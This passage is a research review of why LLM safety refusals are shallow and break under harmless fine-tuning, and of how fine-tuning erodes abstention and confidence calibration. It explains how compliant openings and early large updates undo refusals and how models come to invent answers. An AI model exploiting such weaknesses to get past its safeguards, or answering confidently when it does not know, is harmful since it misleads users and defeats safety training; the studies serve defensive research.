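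The choice of test can even reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama 8B model that, after training on grade-school math problems, was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails. A change of a few points after training on a narrow task may therefore be noise or an artifact of the benchmark. The increases of 50 points or more in Guo and colleagues' experiments are too large to explain this way.

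### Safety training changes mainly the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that refusals are fragile because safety training changes so little of an answer. They compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from, one token at a time, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives a possible next token probability p and the pretrained model gives it probability b, then

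divergence = sum over possible tokens of p × ln(p / b)

Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token 98% and the pretrained model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.98 × ln(9.8) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.2. At a later position where the two models give a token 60% and 55%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

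The researchers measured this divergence along harmful answers to the 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

A few words can have such a large effect because pretrained models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Starting the pretrained Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, although it had received no safety training. The same opening reduced the pretrained Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore produce refusals largely by making their openings more likely.

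The usual training doesn't require more than that. People who write example refusals begin them at the first word, so the examples don't show a model stopping partway through a dangerous answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to learn to stop there. Human judgments may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens.

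### How harmless examples disturb the opening

If a refusal depends on its first few tokens, a small change to their probabilities can undo it. Suppose a model starts to comply 1% of the time and completes a harmful answer in 90% of those cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.9%. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the compliant opening to 30%, the overall rate rises to 27%, even though the model's behavior after that opening hasn't changed.

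Harmless data can cause such a shift by accident. Chat models learn to give very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when they reply to ordinary requests. Responses in task datasets usually start directly with the summary or the database query. The model gives that first token a low probability, so the error and the resulting weight update are large. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disturb the openings of refusals.

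The timing of the damage supports them. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations for more than 600 steps, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 25.5%, and it had already reached 22.1% after the first 10 steps. When they fine-tuned it on database queries instead, the rate was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end.

The researchers then repeated the training with a warm-up, a common technique that raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, here over the first 10 steps. They also tested a version of the model that had first received deeper safety training, described in the next subsection. The table shows harmfulness rates after fine-tuning, averaged over repeated runs in the ordinary case.

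| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With warm-up | After deeper safety training, no warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Warm-up prevented most of the damage without making the model worse at its new task. The model scored 51.9 on the summaries with warm-up and 51.7 without. This helps separate the two causes suggested in 2023. If learning to be helpful on these tasks required the model to become less willing to refuse, a model that learned them equally well should have lost as many refusals. So most of the loss on these datasets looks like incidental forgetting caused by how training began.

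It is unclear how general this is. The same three datasets hardly affected Gemma 1.1 7B, whose rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%, though the researchers trained it with a lower learning rate. Training on broad instruction data, as in the 2023 experiments, may also increase compliance more than training on a narrow task does.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

To make the alignment deeper, Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases the refusal came at the start, as usual, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's other behavior, they added ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

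After this training, the model differed from the pretrained one well beyond the opening of its responses, and harmless fine-tuning weakened its refusals much less, as the last column of the table shows. The quality of its answers fell only slightly. Judges preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The deeper model had also seen more refusals, which might have protected it regardless of where they occurred. The results from Guo and colleagues make this less likely, since their models lost most of their refusals despite 10,000 extra examples. But Guo and colleagues trained different models under harsher conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

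*ShallowDefend* (2026) adds depth in another way, by training a model to assess a request before committing to a decision about it. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The concentration of divergence in the first few words therefore comes from common training methods, and developers can change it.

### Why the training signal fades after the opening

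Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why ordinary safety training stays shallow. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) considers training that penalizes harmful answers while keeping the model close to its pretrained version. Young proves that the training signal at each position is the covariance, across possible next tokens, between the weight change that would make a token more likely and the expected harm of the finished answer if that token follows the text so far.

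Suppose an answer that begins with "Sure" has a 90% chance of being harmful, while one that begins with "I" has a 1% chance. The first token has a large effect on h, so training strongly favors "I". Ten tokens into the refusal, the chance of harm may be 1% whichever token comes next. The covariance is then zero, so that position provides no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the outcome is settled.

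Young concludes from this that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them. The conclusion depends on how early in an answer the outcome is settled. If a model often changes course halfway through, later tokens still affect the expected harm and receive a training signal. The theory also treats harm as a fixed, known score, whereas real training uses a learned reward model that makes mistakes. Because the same weights produce every token, training on the opening can also change later tokens, though Young shows that these side effects are unrelated to harm.

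In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from the fact that pretrained models tend to continue whatever they have begun. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, q might be 0.05, so the push is 0.95, while a later token with a q of 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05.

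Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the correct next token, q, rises sharply after the first few positions but settles at around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes values close to 1. Their bound on the size of later updates scales with the square root of 2(1 − q). This factor equals 1 when q is 0.5, so the bound guarantees no reduction at that level. The measurements support the claim that the signal weakens after the first few positions, but not that it vanishes.

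### Rival explanations

Other researchers look for the cause in the training data, in how the weights change, or in the network's later layers. These explanations can be compatible with shallow alignment, which concerns position within the answer.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hsiung and colleagues that attributes the loss to similarity between the task data and the safety data. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how far they shift a model's activations toward compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals, while training on randomly chosen examples often broke the refusals.

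To test the role of content more directly, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama 3.2 1B had written itself. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers did far less damage to its safety, which improved slightly at first with the Dolly questions. The examples still paired requests with answers, which means the format alone can't explain the damage. But a model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so they also produce smaller updates. The result is therefore consistent with either unfamiliar content or large early updates causing the damage.

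Some researchers attribute the weakening of refusals to a few unusual examples whose updates conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With one selection method, the standard Llama model then gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage, but most of it remained.

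Another explanation, called elasticity, is that fine-tuning pulls models back toward their pretraining behavior. Wang and colleagues attribute it to Ji and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning quickly undoes alignment because a model has seen so much more pretraining data than alignment data. Wang and colleagues' own experiment offers limited evidence about this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along two directions, one produced by training on safe answers and the other by training on unsafe ones. The weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction but hardly at all along the safe one. If fine-tuning had simply reversed the model's safety training, we would expect the weights to move backward along the safe direction. But the researchers derived that direction from a new round of safety training, which may have changed the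 weights differently from the original round.

Wang and colleagues also found that the damage came late. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, and dropped below 1 only later. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw safety collapse within 10 steps, but the difference may come from the training method, since Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters rather than all the weights. Guo and colleagues saw both early and late damage in the standard Llama 3.1 model. With full fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe answers was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. With adapters, it rose from 2.4% to 44.8%. Large early updates may cause the sudden losses, while accumulated drift may cause the gradual ones.

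Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning disrupts routing, meaning that the network still represents a request as harmful but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. To look for the refusal signal, they converted each layer's activations into scores for possible first words of the response. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher.

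Their evidence that the last layers are responsible is weaker. They copied the original model's final-layer activations, at the position where the answer begins, into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But a network computes the probabilities of the next word directly from those activations, so copying them would almost certainly have this effect. They also found that the refusal had become 11 times more sensitive to small changes in some final-layer weights, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times more sensitive. Part of that increase may be a result of the weakened refusal rather than a cause of it, since the push 1 − q grows whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse.

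Refusals are also easy to restore. After the 100-example fine-tuning, 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues take both results as signs that the safety-related representations survived. The result from adding an opening phrase is weak evidence, because a refusal opening also made Qi, Panda and colleagues' pretrained models safe. The result from retraining on 10 examples is stronger evidence, and would be more persuasive if we knew how many examples a model without safety training needs.

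Refusals are also simple to repair because the model should refuse the same requests before and after fine-tuning. The 10 examples therefore stay correct no matter how fine-tuning has changed the model, but 10 of its old self-reports might not, because they describe the model before the change.

### Harm remains detectable after refusal weakens

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests most directly whether models still distinguish harmful requests. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to the original models and applied it unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction or changed how the models represent it, the probe should have failed, especially in the models that refused least.

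At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, with an AUC of at least 0.9987, where 1 is perfect. This held even for a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations had moved considerably, but the two kinds of request were no less separated in models that had lost refusals than in models that had kept them.

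The distinction was intact at the end of the user's request but much weaker a few tokens later. Chat models process a short marker after the request, and the distinction has to affect the answer that begins right after it. At the marker's last token, the models with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation. This supports the general idea of disrupted routing without relying on Guo and colleagues' final-layer experiment.

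A probe shows that the information is present, not that the model can use it. The classifier might rely partly on topics or words that are common in dangerous requests, and the result does not show whether the fine-tuned models would call a request harmful if asked. Even so, a model that complies with harmful requests may still represent the difference between them and harmless ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, token probabilities similarly contained information about correctness that the model's stated confidence did not. So an inaccurate self-report after fine-tuning could mean either that the network no longer has the relevant information or that the information no longer affects its answer.

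## Learning new facts makes models answer when they do not know

Abstention, in which a model says "I don't know" instead of guessing, is partly a safety behavior and partly a form of self-knowledge. Developers train it much as they train refusals of dangerous requests. A model can recognize a dangerous request from its wording, but to abstain correctly it needs some internal way to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. As with self-reports, the right response depends on the model. For example, "I don't know" becomes the wrong answer to a question about a company's address once the model has learned that address.

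Knowledge refusals and safety refusals overlap inside the network. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared prompts about fictional things with prompts asking for something sensitive, each matched with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the most similar layer across six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. A probe trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Damage to the shared part could therefore weaken both, though Son and colleagues did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning causes such damage.

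*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how abstention changes during realistic fine-tuning. Most of the relevant experiments instead count wrong answers after a model has learned new facts.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

By 2023, John Schulman and others had suggested that fine-tuning can teach models to make things up. If the training answers contain facts a model doesn't know, it may learn to give plausible answers even when it doesn't know the correct ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model about each fact with 10 different sets of worked examples, taking its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the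 top answer was right every time.

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on questions about other facts. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the models had learned few of them. After 50 passes, the models had learned them all. By that point, a model trained only on unknown facts got 55.8% of the highly known test questions right, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point.

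A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were not in the training set, though by less.

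In another version, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 43%, so the model was mainly declining questions it would have got wrong. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell much more, from 57% to 22%.

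### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues thought the models had learned a habit of answering without knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that learning new facts damages stored ones. They call this factual forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on the known facts alone, accuracy ended at 96%.

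To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones and by no more than 4 points when they were identifiers. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with random characters. The table shows the results for 10,000 places of each kind.

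| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each place has a vector k, its key, and each country has an output vector u. The memory is a matrix that links keys to outputs, and the model names the country with the highest score. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of Greece for Milan:

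change = learning rate × [u(Greece) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

Here ū is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If the two keys have nothing in common, the last factor is zero and the answer for Milan does not change. If they overlap, many such changes can add up until another country scores higher than Italy. Facts whose correct answer has only a small lead should be lost first, and accuracy did fall more on facts the model had known only under some prompts (from about 64% to 43%) than on highly known facts.

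Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found similar damage in small models trained on invented biographies. Within a few hundred steps, fine-tuning on new people corrupted much of what the models had stored about the old ones. The attention patterns, which control what information moves between words, stayed stable. The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy network without attention, so they attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and facts.

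Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. During the rest of training, they penalize the model when its output probabilities differ from the copy's. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts ended at 91% instead of 78%, and the model learned 93% of the new facts instead of 95%. Four methods that constrain the weights instead, including low-rank adapters, left accuracy on known facts between 80% and 83%. Developers who don't need the new facts can update only the attention layers, which kept accuracy at 93% but taught the model only 1% of the new facts.

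Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, the instruction dataset, though there was less damage to prevent. Ordinary training lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, but left it only 2.6 points below the untuned model. With self-distillation, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak.

### Forgetting a fact and learning to guess

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that learned guessing explains the errors, because training on identifiers caused little damage, even though it taught the model to answer about unfamiliar places just as much as training on name-like strings did. But accuracy on well-known facts is a poor test of guessing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will still place Milan in Italy if it remembers where Milan is. The model might also have learned to guess only about strings that look like identifiers. The experiments show that learning new facts damages a model's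 knowledge of old ones, but not whether it also makes models answer when they do not know.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of learned guessing. They fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3 4B on 3,468 answers written by volunteers, then repeated the training after removing every claim the pretrained model could not consistently recall. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the first version declined 4 times and the second 252 times. Almost all the extra refusals were for people about whom the first version had made false claims. In the biographies the models did write, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell by half. The cause of the refusals is not entirely clear. The program that rewrote the answers could substitute a refusal when too little was left, so some of the training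 examples may have taught the model to decline directly.

### Abstention after training on fictional records

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Make It Up*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens chat models' existing tendency to abstain when they don't know an answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on invented business contracts, invented authors, or news from after the models' training data ended. Then they asked the models 187 questions about unrelated fictions, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Human judges checked whether each response clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the subject of the question.

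The researchers had confirmed that the original models admitted ignorance on these questions, but did not publish how often. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on contracts or news abstained less than 5% of the time, and those trained on authors less than 20%. In one example, the researchers asked for the delivery address in a contract between two made-up companies. The original Llama model answered that the contract was not publicly available, while a version trained on other contracts gave a street address.

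The scoring was strict, since an answer of only "I don't know" could fail because it didn't mention the subject. This may partly explain the low scores of R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to express uncertainty. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the fine-tuned models' published answers are clearly made up.

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift in the model's activations. They plotted the original Llama model's last-layer activations along the directions in which its responses to unverifiable questions varied most. The activations for questions about familiar facts were separate from those for questions about invented contracts and authors. After the model was trained on the contracts, its activations for questions about the invented authors overlapped with those for familiar facts, even though it still knew nothing about these authors.

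Their method, Sparse Entity-aware Tuning (SEAT), tries to limit this movement by freezing most of the weights, chosen at random, and adding copies of the training examples with the names replaced by other invented names. Training penalizes the model when its output probabilities on these copies differ from the original model's. The model can then learn about one company while still answering that it doesn't know about others.

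With SEAT, the models abstained on over 95% of the unverifiable questions. For Llama trained on contracts, the abstention rate was 80.6% with frozen weights alone and 63.0% with the penalty alone. Models trained on contracts also abstained on 92% to 96% of questions about the invented authors, and they still answered familiar questions, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Mixing examples of abstention into the training data was less reliable and gave rates from about 80% to below 50%.

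These results are good evidence that SEAT works, but weaker evidence that displacement causes the loss. The penalty directly preserves the original model's responses about unknown names, which would help whatever caused the loss. The researchers also prove that freezing weights lowers the upper limit on how far activations can move in one training step. But the proof assumes equal learning rates, and they used a rate two or three times higher when they froze weights. If the gradient is spread evenly and 80% of the weights are frozen, each update is about 0.45 times as large as an ordinary update at the same rate. Tripling the rate makes it about 1.3 times as large.

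### Whether models lose the signal or the habit

As with weakened refusals, a model that stops abstaining may have lost the internal signal, the tendency to act on it, or both. Abstention rates can't separate these possibilities, because the model gives the same invented answer in each case. The signal can exist without the tendency to act on it. Zucchet and colleagues' small models, which were not trained to abstain, gave overconfident answers about people absent from their training data, but they were less confident in these answers than in those about people in the data.

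Shen and colleagues' plots show only a few directions in the activations, so the signal that fine-tuning appears to erase could survive in others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, looked for it with probes, which can use any direction. They trained the probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions on the original Llama 3.1 8B, then applied them unchanged to a version fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The probes still separated the questions well, much as the probe in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* still detected harmful requests. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model kept its awareness of what it knows and lost only the ability to express it, and they note that abstention recovered after about 60 training steps.

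Retraining on "I don't know" examples mainly made the model more willing to refuse, and hardly more selective. Across five tests, it raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified, from 52% to 71%. But a model that refuses everything scores 67% if half the questions are unanswerable, and the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions rose only from 31 to 33 points. Resetting selected neurons to their original weights widened the gap to 43 points, but that could have restored the model's ability to detect what it doesn't know as well as its tendency to say so.

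The probes are therefore the best evidence that the signal survives, but they used questions with false premises, which a network might recognize as odd without representing what it knows. The probed models were also trained on real questions rather than invented records, so the result does not show that the signal survived in Shen and colleagues' models. Testing those models with the same kind of probe would help settle the matter.

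A model may also give a wrong answer because it has forgotten the fact. "I don't know" is then the correct response to a question the model used to answer correctly, and a signal that still marks the fact as known is out of date. Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right, so their results do not show whether the models became less confident about the facts they had forgotten.

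## Confidence estimates that do not follow changing knowledge

A model should become less confident about facts it forgets and more confident about facts it learns. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence estimates change this way in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They call an estimator persistently calibrated if it stays accurate without retraining as the model's knowledge changes.

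### The models and the estimators

The researchers used pretraining checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For the Olmo models, they fitted estimators to the checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining and tested them at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. Marin has six available checkpoints, so they fitted them to the first three and tested them on the last three. The models learned a lot over this period. For example, Olmo 3 7B answered 51.9% of questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA correctly at 10% of pretraining and 65.6% at the end.

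The main tests used TriviaQA and clues from the quiz show Jeopardy, with about 5,000 questions from each for fitting the estimators and another 5,000 for testing. A smaller biomedical set, BioASQ, tested whether the estimators worked on a new subject.

The simplest estimator, self-consistency, needs no training. Its confidence estimate is the probability the checkpoint gives to its top answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. The main trained estimator is a low-rank adapter that makes the model rate its answer from 0 to 9. The researchers fitted one adapter to the early checkpoints and another, which they call the oracle, to the later checkpoints. They did not fit the oracle on the test questions. The gap between the two adapters shows how much accuracy the early one loses because the model has changed.

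### Questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong

An estimator can have a good AUC on the full set of test questions without following changes in the model's knowledge, because successive checkpoints mostly know the same facts and the estimator can learn which questions are easy. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues had an early checkpoint rate its own answers and reused those ratings for the later checkpoints. The reused ratings still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85, although they used no information about the later checkpoints or their answers.

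The researchers therefore also tested the estimators on contrast sets. The contrast set for a pair of checkpoints contains the questions that only one of them answers correctly. For the 40% and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, it contained 753 of the 4,960 TriviaQA questions. The final checkpoint answered 527 of these correctly, and the 40% checkpoint answered the other 226 correctly.

An estimator based only on a question's difficulty gives both checkpoints the same confidence, say 70%. On a contrast set, exactly one checkpoint answers each question correctly, so every confidence appears equally often on right and wrong answers. The AUC is then exactly 0.5, which is what the copied ratings scored. To score higher, an estimator has to respond to a difference between the checkpoints or between their answers.

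The confidences also need an adjustment, because a contrast set is not a random sample. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Confidence of 80% is then right in general, but on the contrast set each checkpoint is right only half the time. The researchers correct for this by converting confidences p₁ and p₂ into the chance that the first checkpoint is the one that is right:

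adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first checkpoint is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives adjusted confidences of about 0.73 and 0.27. The formula treats the two checkpoints as independent even though one developed from the other, but a conversion fitted to the data led to the same conclusions.

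### Good overall scores, weaker scores on changed knowledge

In the table, the first number in each pair is the AUC on all questions and the second is the AUC on the contrast sets. The last column gives the contrast-set AUC of a rule that ignores the question and always favors the later checkpoint.

| Model and questions | Self-consistency | Early adapter | Oracle | Favor the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
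| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.890 / 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.840 | 0.783 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 / 0.808 | 0.860 / 0.688 | 0.898 / 0.827 | 0.712 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 | 0.633 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 | 0.735 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 | 0.653 |

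For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, self-consistency had nearly the same AUC as the oracle across all questions (0.886 against 0.890) but a lower one on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). After its confidences were rescaled with a correction fitted to the early checkpoints, self-consistency had an expected calibration error close to zero across all questions, but its contrast-set AUC was still only 0.755.

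Even 0.760 overstates how well self-consistency follows particular facts. Marin improved so much between checkpoints that always favoring the later one scores 0.735. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a balanced measure, which gives equal weight to questions the model learned and questions it lost. By this measure, self-consistency gives the right answer the higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the early adapter, 73% for the oracle and 50% for chance. All three respond to changes in knowledge but often miss them.

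A high score on a contrast set does not prove self-knowledge either, because an estimator can score well by checking the answer. An early Marin checkpoint that used the early adapter to judge the later checkpoints' Jeopardy answers had a contrast-set AUC of 0.843. The later checkpoints scored only 0.759 when they judged their own answers with the same adapter, and even the oracle scored lower than the early checkpoint. The researchers suggest that a third checkpoint can act as a tiebreaker. Wrong answers tend to differ between checkpoints, so a third one will often rate the right answer as more plausible, even if it would have answered incorrectly itself.

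An unrelated model can do the same if it knows enough. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) recommends training one model to predict whether other models' answers are correct, and reports that this judge works on model families it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues tested such a judge, built on Qwen3-8B. On the TriviaQA contrast sets, it did slightly better than the oracle for Olmo 3 7B (0.808 against 0.795) but much worse for Olmo 3 32B (0.727 against 0.827). It also knew fewer of the answers to the larger model's contrast questions. An outside judge with fixed knowledge will therefore become less useful as the model it judges improves.

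### Many estimators fit one checkpoint

The researchers think the early adapters often fail because many different rules give good confidence estimates for one checkpoint, but only a few of them still work after the model changes. To test this, they trained adapters on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the first and random labels for the second. Performance generally collapsed on the second checkpoint but didn't suffer on the first, so an adapter that is accurate for one version of a model can be useless for the next.

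Estimators transfer better from earlier checkpoints to later ones than the reverse. An adapter fitted to Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter fitted to the finished model. That second adapter scored only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint, where the adapter fitted to that checkpoint scored 0.860. One possible reason is that features a network develops early tend to persist, while an adapter fitted late may depend on features that did not exist earlier. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) also found good forward transfer. A probe fitted to an early checkpoint of Apertus 8B had an AUC of 0.74 on the last checkpoint, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted to the last one. But both results cover all questions, so much of the transfer could come from recognizing easy ones.

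Fitting one adapter to several checkpoints should favor rules that keep working as the model changes, and it usually helped. Marin gained the most. Fitting its early adapter to three checkpoints instead of one raised its contrast-set AUC from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy and from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA. On the balanced measure, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 70% on Jeopardy but stayed at 61% on TriviaQA, so the TriviaQA gain came mostly from giving later checkpoints more confidence in general. The Olmo models gained at most 0.03 in AUC, and Olmo 3 7B gained nothing on TriviaQA.

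The oracle also improved when all the later checkpoints shared one adapter instead of each having its own. For Olmo 3 7B on Jeopardy, sharing an adapter and using all the checkpoints' answers raised the oracle's contrast-set AUC from 0.826 to 0.855. Using all the answers with separate adapters raised it only to 0.833, while sharing an adapter but using only one checkpoint's answers raised it to 0.841. On TriviaQA, either change alone lowered the AUC and only the combination raised it, so it is hard to say which change matters more.

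### Whether confidence is about the model itself

If a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for language models in general, it will not change when that one model learns the answer. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether confidence reflects this general difficulty, using 20 models from seven developers on six benchmarks. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer. If confidence reflects a model's own knowledge, a model that answers yes should be right more often than one that answers no. To check this, they compared models in pairs and correlated differences in confidence with differences in performance.

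On factual questions from the SQuAD benchmark, with the source passages removed, the average correlation was 0.037. Even this small correlation could come from differences in overall ability between models. If a weak model always answers "no" when asked whether it can solve a problem, and a strong one always answers "yes", they will look well calibrated when compared, even though neither model's answer depends on the question. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one of competition mathematics, where it came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. The reasoning models often solved the problem before answering whether they could, which requires no self-knowledge.

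Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's difficulty estimate is about as informative about other models as about itself. This resembles Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe AI assistants in general. In six of seven further tests, the average judgment of all the models predicted one model's correct answers better than 20 judgments from that model did, and the seventh was nearly a tie. But averaging many models' judgments removes a lot of noise, so the average could predict better even if each model knew something about itself. The pairwise test has a similar weakness, since it measured confidence coarsely, with a single yes-or-no answer per question.

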